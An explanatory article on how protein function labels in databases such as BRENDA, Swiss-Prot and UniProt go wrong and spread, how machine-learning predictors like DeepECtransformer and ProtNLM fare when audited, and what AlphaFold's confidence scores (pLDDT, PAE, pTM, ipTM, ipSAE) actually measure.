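From these results, Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the class had the wrong label. They extrapolated from 41 tested proteins to the more than 800 sequences without the usual domain, which make up 78% of the class. The inference is still reasonable, because none of the 41 gave good evidence of belonging to the class. The ten inactive proteins with the usual domain are harder to interpret. Some may have the wrong label, but others may have folded badly in *E. coli*.

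By BRENDA's 2019 release, the estimated share of wrong labels had risen to 87%. The class had grown to 1,659 sequences, while the number with the usual domain had fallen by 11. The study gives 601 as the starting size, but its percentages fit only if 601 is the increase. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports that a newer annotation program did not assign the EC 1.1.3.15 label to 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 ones. This agrees with the laboratory study, although a label isn't necessarily wrong because a program didn't assign it.

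The errors may have started when biochemists misread experiments. Rembeza and Engqvist note that the discoverers of one of these dehydrogenases mistook it for an oxidase, which put it in EC 1.1.3.15. Researchers made a similar mistake about an *E. coli* enzyme, whose class later merged with EC 1.1.3.15. Similar proteins could then have received the label automatically, though the team says it can only speculate about this.

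Rembeza and Engqvist also looked at all the other classes in BRENDA. They grouped near-identical sequences and compared about 5.3 million representatives with the nearest characterised enzyme in the same class. Nearly 18% shared less than 25% of their amino acids with that enzyme, and a similar share lacked its domains. Even among lipases, which manufacturers use in detergents, 54.7% of the sequences were below 25%.

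This 18% is a warning sign, but the true error rate could be lower or higher. It could be lower because unrelated proteins sometimes evolve to catalyse the same reaction, and then they correctly share an EC number. The relevant experiment may also exist but be missing from the databases. BRENDA and Swiss-Prot each listed roughly 31,000 proteins with experimental evidence, but only 11,498 appeared in both. The rate could be higher because a label can be wrong even when the sequences are quite similar, as the mandelate racemase case shows.

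### The mistake that lasted twenty years

Pop and colleagues cite an error that began in the 1990s and persisted for more than 20 years. Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013) traced its history in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*. The error involves ureidoglycolate, a small molecule that many organisms produce when they break down purines, which are components of DNA. One type of enzyme splits ureidoglycolate to release urea, and another releases ammonia. Both reactions also produce glyoxylate.

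The trouble began when two different enzymes were given the same name. Yeast researchers called their urea-releasing enzyme "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" and used that name when they published the sequence of its gene, DAL3, in 1991. By then, other researchers had found the ammonia-releasing enzyme in soybeans. In 1992, the Enzyme Commission gave the soybean enzyme the number EC 3.5.3.19 and made "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" its official name.

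The October 1993 release of Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database, gave the yeast protein the soybean enzyme's EC number and reaction. The 1991 paper had stated neither an EC number nor the exact reaction, so a curator had to fill them in by hand and took them from the wrong enzyme, which had the same name. Automatic annotation then copied the mistake to thousands of related genes.

Experiments on a related *E. coli* protein, AllA, did not expose the error because the researchers measured glyoxylate, which both reactions produce. Another group later determined AllA's three-dimensional structure, and their paper repeated the ammonia reaction listed in databases. Databases then cited that paper as evidence for the label. Researchers studying a fungus that causes serious lung disease also interpreted their results on the assumption that the fungus's version of the enzyme released ammonia.

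Percudani and colleagues mixed AllA with ureidoglycolate and saw no ammonia until they added urease, an enzyme that breaks urea down into ammonia, so AllA must have been releasing urea. An earlier laboratory study had reported the same result, but most databases had not changed. Percudani and colleagues think this was partly because nobody had submitted a sequence record with the correct label. They submitted one and wrote to the curators. Of the databases they checked, only MetaCyc, a hand-curated collection of metabolic pathways, had both enzymes right.

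### Tracing the copies

A harmless typo shows how labels spread between database entries. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis, 2015) found 99 protein entries with "Putative" misspelled as "Putaitve". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, which suggests that programs had copied the typo from one similar protein to another. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) later found the typo in 83 GenBank records and in 46 records of RefSeq, a related reference collection, even though many of the earliest entries had been corrected.

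Bell and colleagues extracted the comments from old releases of UniProt and tracked each sentence from entry to entry. A 2012 release of TrEMBL contained about 26.7 million sentences, but only 8,131 different ones. Some sentences stayed in other entries after curators had removed them from the entry where they first appeared. Bell and colleagues examined a sample of these and judged some to be wrong. Others may have been correct, since a statement can be false for the original protein but true for a related one.

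Goudey and colleagues propose treating all sequence databases as one network. Each record is a point, and a link can mean that one record gave rise to another, that an annotation passed between them, or that their contents are similar. Software could then look for records that don't match the records they are linked to. In one of their examples, eight protein records have nearly identical sequences. Six are labelled as coming from a worm and two as coming from a human, so the two human records are worth checking.

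This approach works best when most of the neighbours are right. In EC 1.1.3.15 most of them are wrong, so a program that follows the majority could flag the correct labels as errors. Holliday and colleagues call this reliance on the majority "proof by repetition". A program could avoid it by giving more weight to records of proteins similar to those tested in experiments. As a first step, Goudey and colleagues compared 10.6 million bacterial enzyme records with proteins whose EC number had experimental support. About 19% were less than 35% identical to even the closest such protein with the same number, so copying their labels calls for caution.

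Many links between records are also missing. Goudey and colleagues found that 73% of the 123 million bacterial records they examined in GenBank had structured information about the source of their annotation. In about a tenth of those, the source record no longer existed or had merged with another. The researchers conclude that tracing an annotation back to its source, let alone passing on a correction, is close to impossible in GenBank. Corrections can only be passed along the chain if each entry includes the specific record its annotation was based on, so an evidence tag such as "inferred from similarity" would not be enough.

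Even a well-known correction in one database may not reach others. Until 2008, Swiss-Prot listed a surface protein of the Nipah virus as an enzyme because it closely resembles a group of viral enzymes. Swiss-Prot then removed the enzyme label, but Silveira and colleagues found that the PDB still classified the protein as an enzyme several years later. Errors in archives such as GenBank are also hard to correct because depositors own their records and curators generally cannot change them.

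Corrections spread much better when labels come from a shared rule that programs apply repeatedly. *Term Matrix*, a paper about quality control in the Gene Ontology, explains that one wrong rule can affect hundreds or thousands of labels, and that fixing the rule fixes them all. *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster* reports that biologists reviewing fruit fly enzymes removed more than 1,000 incorrect or redundant labels and also filed more than 500 requests to repair the programs that produce labels. The maintainers have dealt with nearly all of the requests, which should stop many of the errors from coming back.

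But someone still has to notice the error and read the evidence. Price and Arkin looked at 32 papers from late 2016 that reported the functions of microbial proteins. More than seven years later, curated databases listed the key proteins from only half of those papers as characterised. Swiss-Prot has roughly three full-time curators for all the proteins of bacteria and archaea.

### How much harm do the errors do?

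Pop and colleagues think database errors may have had little effect overall, because they cancel out, get lost in the volume of data, or are discovered in follow-up experiments.

The evidence on over-specific labels supports this view to some extent. If most wrong labels still get an enzyme's general type right, they have little effect on studies that need only that. A biologist who wants to know what share of a genome encodes transporters can tolerate many mistakes about which sugar each one carries. Error rates also seem to be lowest in Swiss-Prot, which concentrates on the proteins that biologists study most.

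Copied errors are less likely to cancel out than independent ones, because many of them point in the same direction. If a program labels a whole family of fuconate dehydratases as mandelate racemases, every genome with a member of that family appears to have an ability it lacks. More genomes may not fix this, because each one can add copies of the same mistake.

Follow-up experiments do catch errors, but they are slow and have to test the right thing. An early follow-up experiment on AllA made the wrong label look more secure. Pop and colleagues cite Rembeza and Engqvist as an example of careful checking. That study needed 122 synthetic genes to check one enzyme class, and BRENDA has more than 8,000 others.

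The closest thing to a measurement of the effect on biology comes from the staff of BioCyc, a collection of genome and pathway databases that includes MetaCyc. In *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026) compared the automatic annotation of ten bacterial genomes with the version that curators produced after reading the literature. The curators renamed about a quarter of the 26,126 proteins. Roughly half of these changes were stylistic, and the rest altered the stated function of an average of 13% of the proteins in each genome.

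These corrections changed which metabolic pathways the bacteria were predicted to have. The automatic version had predicted about 205 pathways per genome, and curators added or removed an average of about 90. Someone who used the uncurated version to work out which nutrients a bacterium can make would often have got a different answer than the curated version gives.

Caspi and colleagues also estimate the risk for a typical experiment. Suppose a researcher finds ten genes that become more active under some condition, and each has a 13.5% chance of a wrong label. The chance that at least one label is wrong is then

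1 − (1 − 0.135)^10 ≈ 0.77

This 77% is probably too high an estimate of outright mistakes. Many of the curators' changes replaced labels that were incomplete but not false, by giving a function to a "hypothetical protein" or making a vague label more precise. The calculation also treats the ten genes as independent, although genes that respond together often work together. However, curators could mostly correct only proteins that someone had studied, so the estimate leaves out errors in unstudied proteins, which would raise it.

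Biologists have measured error rates for selected enzymes, the persistence of some errors, and the effect of curation on ten genomes. Nobody appears to have measured how often a wrong label changes the conclusion of a published study. The lung fungus study shows that this can happen, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often. Wasted work is even harder to count, because a team that spends months testing an enzyme on the wrong substance may never publish the failure or learn that the label caused it.

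## Do machine-learning predictors make fewer mistakes?

A machine-learning predictor learns from millions of labelled sequences which patterns go with which function, instead of copying the label of a new protein's closest match. In principle, it can detect the few amino acids that separate two related enzymes, and it can label proteins that have no close match. Several recent predictors beat copying on standard tests, but much of the improvement comes from labelling more proteins. The predictors are least reliable on proteins unlike any that a laboratory has studied.

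### One predictor and its test scores

DeepECtransformer is a useful case because its developers applied it to one of the best-studied bacteria, and experts later checked the results by hand. The program, described in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), uses a neural network to read a protein's amino-acid sequence and score each of 2,802 EC numbers. It assigns every number whose score passes a threshold. If none passes, it searches Swiss-Prot for a similar enzyme and copies that enzyme's number.

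The team took 22 million enzyme sequences from UniProt and split them at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Two quantities describe the result. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall is the share of true labels that the program finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DeepECtransformer reached an F1 of 0.96 on the test sequences, against 0.73 for DIAMOND, a fast program for finding similar sequences and copying their labels. The whole gain came from recall, which was 95% against 59%. DeepECtransformer's precision was slightly lower, at 97.1% against 98.1%. Because it labelled so many more enzymes, these figures imply that it also produced more than twice as many wrong labels.

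The test was also easier than real use, because a random split puts close relatives of the same enzyme in both the training and test data. At most about 1% of the 22 million labels could have come from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt. The rest came from TrEMBL's automatic annotation, so a "right" answer was usually one that matched an earlier program's output.

Kim and colleagues then ran DeepECtransformer on 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions had little experimental support. It assigned EC numbers to 464 of them, compared with 82 for the team's previous program. From those of the 464 that were likely to dissolve well, the team randomly picked three for a laboratory test, one from each of three major enzyme classes. All three catalysed the predicted reaction, but three proteins are too few to rule out many errors among the other 461.

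### Checking 453 predictions by hand

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues reviewed 453 of the predictions, comparing each one with the protein's UniProt entry, other databases and the published experiments.

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but vaguer than the UniProt entry | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
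| Undecided | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong, because other evidence rules the function out | 77 | 17% |
| Wrong, because the function belongs to a related protein | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong, because the program repeated a frequent label | 126 | 28% |

In total, 166 predictions were correct and 245 conflicted with the evidence. Most of the correct ones were not discoveries. UniProt listed the identical EC number for 121 of them, and 87% of these labels were already in the UniProt version that supplied the training data. Agreement with UniProt does not confirm a prediction experimentally, so some of the 136 predictions could still be wrong.

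Excluding functions already listed in UniProt and vaguer labels, 290 predictions were new. The evidence supported three of them and contradicted 245 (84%).

That figure would be too pessimistic for a typical genome, because biologists have studied *E. coli* for decades and the proteins that still have no known function are the difficult ones. The reviewers did not run an older program on the same proteins, so the audit measures how often DeepECtransformer was wrong but not whether simple copying would have done better. They relied on published evidence and their own judgement, without new laboratory tests.

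### Where the wrong labels came from

Many of the 77 predictions that other evidence rules out made no sense for *E. coli*. For example, DeepECtransformer labelled the protein YjhQ as mycothiol synthase, but *E. coli* does not make mycothiol and lacks the other genes needed to make it. It also labelled PerR, a protein that switches genes on and off, as an enzyme that makes a particular change to transfer RNA, which carries amino acids to where proteins are made. Another *E. coli* enzyme, Tgt, already makes this change, and mutants without Tgt do not make it at all, so PerR cannot be making it too.

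A biologist can reject such labels by checking whether the cell makes the substance and whether another gene already accounts for the reaction. DeepECtransformer works from one sequence at a time, so it can't check a label against the rest of the genome.

The 42 confusions between related proteins are the same mistake that copying programs make. YeiI belongs to a large family of enzymes that attach phosphate to sugars and similar molecules. UniProt lists it under the partial number EC 2.7.1.-, which doesn't specify the molecule it acts on. DeepECtransformer completed the number by predicting that YeiI is a pseudouridine kinase. But another member of the family, PsuK, has that role, and *E. coli* cannot live on pseudouridine without PsuK.

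The network's design makes this kind of error more likely. Kim and colleagues removed all partial EC numbers from the training data, so the network can give only a complete number or nothing, and not a broader answer such as "a sugar kinase of some kind".

Repeated labels were the largest group. DeepECtransformer labelled 12 of the 453 proteins as histidine kinases, which bacteria use to sense their surroundings. *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases, so the repetition alone would not be suspicious, but none of the 12 proteins resembles one in sequence. Experiments have confirmed that eight of them have a different function, and one of those eight, FepE, helps transport iron. DeepECtransformer also gave 15 proteins the label of the same sugar-import system, though 11 of them belong to unrelated families of transporters.

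De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the network detects nothing informative in a sequence, it predicts labels that were common in its training data. They tested this with a method that estimates how much each amino acid contributed to a prediction. In correct predictions, a few positions, often at known active sites, contributed strongly. In all three groups of wrong predictions, contributions were close to zero along the whole sequence.

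That result helps to explain why Kim and colleagues were optimistic in the original study about how DeepECtransformer makes its predictions. They had found that the network gave weight to active sites and binding sites, but their main examples were well-characterised enzymes. For unfamiliar proteins, it can produce an equally specific label without any such basis.

### What a protein can do and what it does in the cell

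One of the wrong labels belonged to YciO, a protein that had passed the laboratory test. DeepECtransformer predicted that YciO makes a compound that *E. coli* needs to modify its tRNA. The enzyme known to make this compound is TsaC, a relative of YciO. The most similar sequence in the training data also had TsaC's function, so copying that sequence's label would probably have given the same result.

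Kim and colleagues mixed YciO with the starting materials and detected the reaction. They reported that YciO was roughly 6 to 13 times as active as the corresponding enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC, at the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions. YciO produced 0.14 nanomoles of the compound per litre each minute, and TsaC produced 2,800, or 20,000 times as much.

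The genetic evidence is stronger. In *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, Thomas (2025) describes earlier work by de Crécy-Lagard showing that *E. coli* cannot survive without TsaC, even when the cell makes extra YciO. If YciO did the same job as TsaC in the cell, the extra YciO should have kept the cell alive.

YciO's real function is unknown. Unlike TsaC, it has a positively charged patch on its surface that would suit binding to RNA. In many species, its gene sits next to the gene for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA, another part of the protein-making machinery. YciO's weak activity in the test tube may be left over from an ancestor it shares with TsaC.

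Part of the disagreement is about what a label means. An EC number describes a reaction, and YciO can catalyse this one, so Kim and colleagues' measurement may be sound. It might even be useful to an engineer looking for an enzyme to evolve into a better one. But most people who look up a protein want to know its role in the organism. A computer model of *E. coli* that assigned this reaction to both YciO and TsaC would wrongly predict that the cell survives without TsaC.

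Of the other two test proteins, De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted the label for YgfF, which an existing classification of its family also supported, and left YjdM undecided. YjdM breaks down a phosphorus compound in the test tube, but its gene is rarely near other genes for using such compounds, and earlier genetic work had refuted a role for it in that process. DeepECtransformer gave its highest score, 0.91, to YciO's label, which the evidence contradicts. The labels for YgfF and YjdM scored 0.63 and 0.61.

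Current predictors still seem to be less accurate at predicting the biological process a protein takes part in than its molecular function. The Gene Ontology has separate terms for the two. In its June release notes for the predictor DeepGO, the Saudi university KAUST (2026) reports scores of 0.664 out of 1 for molecular function and 0.525 for biological process. The two sets of terms differ in size and detail, so the gap between the scores is only a rough guide to the difference in difficulty.

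### The attention paid to the correction

The errors were found partly by luck. According to Thomas, de Crécy-Lagard knew from her own experiments that the claim about YciO was wrong, which prompted her and her colleagues to examine the other predictions. Kim and colleagues had chosen their three test proteins from 179 candidates. If they had chosen different ones, the rest of the list might have gone unchecked.

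Thomas, a data scientist, uses the two papers to argue that science rewards building models far more than checking them. By June 2025 the original paper had 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research outputs on Altmetric, a service that measures online attention. The audit, then still a preprint, had a small fraction of the views and citations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original had been out in a prominent journal since 2023, while the audit wasn't published in a journal until July 2025. Some figures that Thomas quotes from the preprint changed in the final version, including the number of repeats, which fell from 148 to 126.

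The gap still matters for anyone who finds the original paper first, because its abstract says that experiments validated the activity predicted for YciO. That prediction had not reached UniProt, the main database, when the reviewers compared the predictions with its August 2024 annotations, which still listed YciO as "uncharacterized". But Kim and colleagues had also run DeepECtransformer on 128 million protein sequences from about 70,600 genomes, too many for experts to review one at a time.

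### ProtNLM, a language model that names proteins

EC numbers apply only to enzymes, but ProtNLM can describe any protein. This Google model has named millions of proteins in UniProt. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), an interview with the Google researcher Andreea Gane, compares the model to machine translation. ProtNLM turns an amino-acid sequence into a name in English. Google trained it on the names in Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, after removing or standardising the unsuitable ones.

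A later version combines several models, some of which also take the organism's name as input. This makes it more likely to label a protein "capsid protein" (a component of a virus's shell) if the protein comes from a virus, and less likely otherwise.

Predicted protein names are hard to grade because one protein can have several correct names. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* (Levy Karin and Steinegger, 2025) reports that ProtNLM reproduced the existing name exactly in 57% of test cases. Curators examined a sample of the rest, from which the developers estimated that another 35% of the total were correct. The curators could neither support nor reject the remaining 8%. These results are good, but the test proteins already had names to compare with. UniProt then used ProtNLM to name 49 million of its 56 million uncharacterised proteins, for which there was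 usually nothing to check the predictions against.

Durairaj, Waterhouse and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe*, tested these names without knowing the right ones. Closely related proteins should have similar names, so inconsistent names among them are a sign of unreliable predictions. The team grouped proteins by sequence similarity, then compared groups with almost no known functions to groups with well-established ones.

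Names varied more in the unknown groups, where the number of different names averaged 19% of the number of proteins, compared with 10% in the well-known groups. For different words, the figures were 7% and 4%. Most groups of both kinds had fairly consistent names, but in one group of 53 proteins that share a predicted fold, the names included "integrase", "dynein light chain" and "NADH-quinone oxidoreductase subunit F", which describe three unrelated proteins.

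The method detects inconsistency, which is not quite the same as error. If ProtNLM gave every member of a family the same wrong name, the method would not flag that family. The 290 inconsistent groups that Durairaj and colleagues identified, which contain about 37,000 proteins, are therefore probably only some of the cases where the model was guessing.

From the first release of 2023, UniProt required a higher confidence score and automatic corroboration before it showed a ProtNLM name, according to Durairaj and colleagues. Many proteins went back to being "uncharacterized". Bateman and colleagues counted 28 million ProtNLM names in 2024, down from the initial 49 million, although other changes to the database may account for part of the drop.

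Existing entries can corroborate a wrong prediction if they contain the same error. A checking tool that Google released in 2022 searched for the predicted name in the protein's own UniProt entry and in the entries of related proteins. This would catch a name that matched none of them, but an error that had already spread through a protein family would count as support.

The 2024 count also predates UniProt's recent removal of near-duplicate proteins, presumably including many that ProtNLM had named. No newer count seems to be available.

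### Predictors that do better than copying

Other predictors have a stronger record than DeepECtransformer. Many developers test theirs on Price-149, a set of 149 bacterial enzymes whose functions were identified through genetic experiments. A predictor therefore can't score well just by agreeing with other programs. The set is also unusually hard. *ProteInfer, deep neural networks for protein functional inference* explains that databases had previously given these proteins wrong or inconsistent labels.

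*Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* compares ten methods on this set. DeepECtransformer, which had an F1 of 0.96 on its developers' own test, scores 0.35, slightly below DIAMOND's 0.39. The two tests average their results differently, but that can't account for such a large drop. CLEAN, another deep-learning predictor, scores 0.49, and HiFi-NN scores 0.62. HiFi-NN makes fewer mistakes than DIAMOND on these enzymes. It finds 70% of the true labels, compared with 38% for DIAMOND, and 62% of the labels it assigns are right, compared with 51%.

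HiFi-NN still copies labels from similar proteins, but with a better measure of similarity. It starts from ESM-2, a protein language model that turns each sequence into a list of numbers. HiFi-NN learns to transform these lists so that enzymes sharing more of their EC number end up closer together. It then labels a new protein from its 20 nearest neighbours. If even the closest neighbour is too far away, it can leave the protein unlabelled.

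The advantage depends on the proteins. HiFi-NN's lead over DIAMOND was greatest for enzymes with only distant relatives in the training data. On 244 enzymes added to Swiss-Prot since the end of July 2023, DIAMOND also did quite well. Most of HiFi-NN's developers work for Basecamp Research, whose private collection of sequences further improved the Price-149 results. The developers did no laboratory tests.

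Predictors can also help find errors already in the databases. HiFi-NN rejected most of the labels in the enzyme class that Rembeza and Engqvist had tested. It also assigned a label to all 1,411 sequences in the class, while two older programs had annotated only 74% and 59% of them. Nobody has checked HiFi-NN's replacement labels in the laboratory, so the wider coverage isn't necessarily an improvement.

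Experiments directly support one of DeepECtransformer's corrections. UniProt listed a protein from the alga *Botryococcus braunii* as a lactate dehydrogenase, and DeepECtransformer predicted a malate dehydrogenase, which acts on a different acid. Kim and colleagues produced the protein and confirmed the prediction. The program's predictions differed from Swiss-Prot's labels for 26,140 proteins in all, and the researchers suggest using such predictions as a list of entries for curators to review. That seems sensible, because a wrong suggestion then takes some of a curator's time but does not become another database label. The suggestions for 5,012 proteins need more caution, because the program added only the last part of an incomplete EC number, which is the part that predictors most often get wrong.

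A predictor can instead stop at the level of detail that the evidence supports. ProteInfer, a neural network from 2023, chose the right broad class for 90% of 119 enzymes from the same experiments that produced Price-149. At the third part of the EC number, it was right 86% of the time but made a prediction in only 77% of cases. Its F1 score for complete EC numbers on Price-149 was only 0.17.

Recent tests have used kinds of enzymes that the predictor has never seen. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) removed 60 enzyme subclasses from the training data, one at a time, and had a classifier predict only the first part of the EC number, which gives the enzyme's broadest category. The classifier was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a simple method based on short stretches of sequence and 14.3% expected from guessing among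 the seven classes. It has learned something general about enzymes, but it still gets the broadest category wrong about half the time when the subclass is new.

General-purpose language models have a similar difficulty. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for assigning EC numbers and argues that the usual tests underestimate these models, partly by not letting them abstain. Even with this corrected, enzymes from rare classes and those with few known relatives remain hard to classify. The paper attributes this to the models' lack of biological knowledge, such as which domains a protein contains and where its active site is.

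Supplying that kind of knowledge does help. In *Lost in Tokenization* (2025), the best result from a general language model given biological context about each protein was an F1 of 0.406 on complete EC numbers. CLEAN, a model trained specifically for the task, scored 0.408. However, the context comes from databases, so a model that relies on it can still repeat their mistakes.

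## What does a confidence score measure?

AlphaFold's confidence scores are easier to test than DeepECtransformer's scores for its labels. Each AlphaFold score estimates how closely a predicted structure would match an experimental structure of the same protein, so researchers can check the estimate once someone solves that structure experimentally. AlphaFold DB shows two of these scores, pLDDT and PAE, for each protein. Three others summarize a whole structure or the contact between chains.

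| Score | What it estimates | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | Share of short distances that the prediction gets right | Local shape |
| PAE | Error in one residue's position relative to another | Placement of a protein's units |
| pTM | Similarity of the whole structure to the real one | Overall fold |
| ipTM | Accuracy of one chain's position relative to another | Contact between chains |
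| ipSAE | The same, using only pairs of residues with a low PAE | Contact between chains that have loose regions |

### Local shape

The pLDDT score is a predicted lDDT, or local distance difference test. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, describe how to calculate the lDDT itself, which requires an experimental structure. A program lists every pair of atoms that are less than 15 ångströms apart in the experimental structure, leaving out pairs within the same residue. It then measures the same distances in the model. A distance counts as preserved if the two values agree within a set tolerance. The program repeats the count for four tolerances and takes the average:

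lDDT = (P₀.₅ + P₁ + P₂ + P₄) / 4

Here P₀.₅ is the share of distances preserved to within 0.5 ångströms, P₁ the share preserved to within 1 ångström, and so on. Suppose two atoms are 8 ångströms apart in the experiment and 9.5 in the model. The difference of 1.5 ångströms is within the two looser tolerances but not the two stricter ones, so this pair contributes one half. A pair with an atom missing from the model contributes nothing.

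The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 on AlphaFold's scale, but even a model with the wrong fold scores well above zero. Mariani and colleagues built 200 such models, and their median score was 0.20.

AlphaFold 2 predicts lDDT for proteins that have no experimental structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that a small network at the end of the program calculates this prediction, called pLDDT, for each residue from the main network's final internal values. The small network learned which internal values went with a high or low lDDT by training on proteins with experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 predicts a version of lDDT that uses only the alpha carbon, one backbone atom in each residue. AlphaFold 3 considers all atoms and, according to EMBL-EBI, gives each atom its own score.

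A pLDDT of 75 means that AlphaFold predicts about 75% of the distances around the residue to be right, averaged over the four tolerances. It does not mean a 75% chance that the residue is in the right place. Very different errors can produce the same score. If every distance is off by 0.7 ångströms, they fail only the strictest tolerance and the score is 75. The score is also 75 if three quarters of the distances are perfect and the rest are off by more than 4 ångströms. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to someone studying how a drug fits into a pocket.

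Mariani and colleagues chose the 15-ångström limit partly so that the score would barely change when one unit of a protein swings relative to another. A protein can therefore have a high pLDDT even if its units are arranged incorrectly.

### The arrangement of the parts

The predicted aligned error, or PAE, covers arrangement. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, sets out the equations. Imagine laying a predicted structure over the experimental one so that the backbone of residue i matches exactly. The aligned error is the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of some other residue, j. AlphaFold divides the possible errors into 64 ranges, each half an ångström wide, and estimates a probability for each range. The PAE is the average error that these probabilities imply:

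PAE(i, j) = Σ p_b × Δ_b

where p_b is the probability of range b and Δ_b is its midpoint. The last range also includes every error above 32 ångströms, so a PAE close to that value means only that AlphaFold cannot place the residue.

The full output is a grid with a value for every ordered pair of residues, or 250,000 values for a protein of 500 residues.

The pTM score reduces the grid to one number. It forecasts the TM-score, a measure of how similar two whole structures are:

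TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (d_j/d₀)²)

L is the number of residues, and d_j is the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of residue j once a program has laid one structure over the other. The program tries many ways of doing this and keeps the highest score. The scale d₀ depends on the protein's length:

d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

For 500 residues, d₀ is about 8 ångströms. A residue in exactly the right place adds 1 to the sum, a residue 8 ångströms away adds 0.5, and a residue 80 ångströms away adds about 0.01. A few badly misplaced residues therefore lower a good model's score only slightly. A TM-score above 0.5 generally means that two structures have the same fold. AlphaFold calculates pTM by using its predicted errors in place of the unknown distances.

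Because pTM is an average over the protein, it can be high even if a small unit is in the wrong place. One group found the wrong arrangement of units in up to a third of models with a pTM above 0.8 (cited in Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, 2024, *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality*).

### Contact between chains

Many proteins work in complexes of two or more chains. The ipTM (interface pTM) score applies the pTM calculation across chains. AlphaFold aligns the structures on a residue in one chain and averages the predicted accuracy over the residues in the other. Researchers use the score to judge whether the predicted contact is right, and often whether the two proteins bind at all.

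Averaging over the whole chain causes trouble when both proteins have long disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Dunbrack demonstrates this with KRAS, a protein often mutated in cancer, and the part of its partner RAF1 that binds to it. With only the folded parts as input, ipTM is 0.9. It stays at 0.9 when Dunbrack adds a disordered stretch to RAF1 alone, but falls to 0.59 with 120 disordered residues on each protein, although the predicted contact is the same. Simple arithmetic accounts for the drop. About 59% of the KRAS residues are now folded and score about 0.9 each, while the other 41% score about 0.2:

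0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61

Dunbrack's alternative, ipSAE, averages only over pairs of residues whose PAE is below a cutoff. It gives 0.8 for the same complex. It also recalculates d₀ from the number of residues that pass the cutoff, so that a few low PAE values can't produce a high score by chance. For RAF1 and RIPK1, two proteins that are not known to bind, the score would be 0.459 with the cutoff alone but is 0.044 with the recalculated d₀.

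In a test on 40 recent complexes and 70 random pairings of their chains, the ipTM values of many real and random pairs overlapped between 0.3 and 0.7. The ipSAE score separated the two groups better. The test was small, and Dunbrack designed both ipSAE and the test. But the KRAS example doesn't depend on the test and is a good reason not to compare the ipTM of a full-length protein with that of a trimmed one.

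### What the scores leave out

These scores all compare one set of coordinates with another, so they contain no direct information about function. For example, the high pLDDT of the malaria protein Q8I3H7 is not evidence for AlphaFold DB's tentative note about the protein's function.

The scores are also a poor guide to movement. Low pLDDT often marks a disordered region, but moderate values don't reliably indicate moderate flexibility. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) cites evidence that pLDDT is unrelated to local flexibility within compactly folded proteins. A loop that moves a great deal can still have a high score, and AlphaFold can give a rigid loop a low score because it had too little information to predict the structure.

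A protein's shape can also depend on molecules that are missing from the prediction. In an example from Jumper and colleagues, AlphaFold accurately placed a protein's side chains around a zinc ion, even though the program doesn't model the ion. Other proteins have regions that are disordered on their own and fold only when they bind a partner. AlphaFold 2 can give such regions a high pLDDT (Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*). The predicted structure may then be right for the bound protein but wrong for the unbound one, and the score doesn't show which state was predicted.

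### How well the scores match experiments

Jumper and colleagues compared pLDDT with the measured lDDT of 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than AlphaFold 2's training data. The best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 80 had a measured score of about 79 on average. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning they were neither too high nor too low overall. Individual chains varied more. The correlation between forecast and measurement was 0.76 for pLDDT and 0.85 for pTM.

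Edmunds and colleagues found a higher correlation for single chains, 0.97. They used 490 models of 26 proteins from CASP15, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Both studies tested AlphaFold 2, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that the score had improved. A correlation depends on how varied the sample is, and the CASP15 set had many models of each protein. One hard protein could add a cluster of low scores and one easy protein a cluster of high scores, which would raise the correlation.

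For complexes, the correlation fell to 0.67 for pLDDT and 0.70 for pTM. The errors were worst among the poorest models, where pTM was up to 0.65 too high and pLDDT up to 0.74 too high, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the excess in pLDDT arises because Edmunds and colleagues compared it with a measured score for all atoms, while AlphaFold 2 predicts a score for alpha carbons, but this difference can't explain a gap of 0.74. For some good complexes, pTM was up to 0.32 too low.

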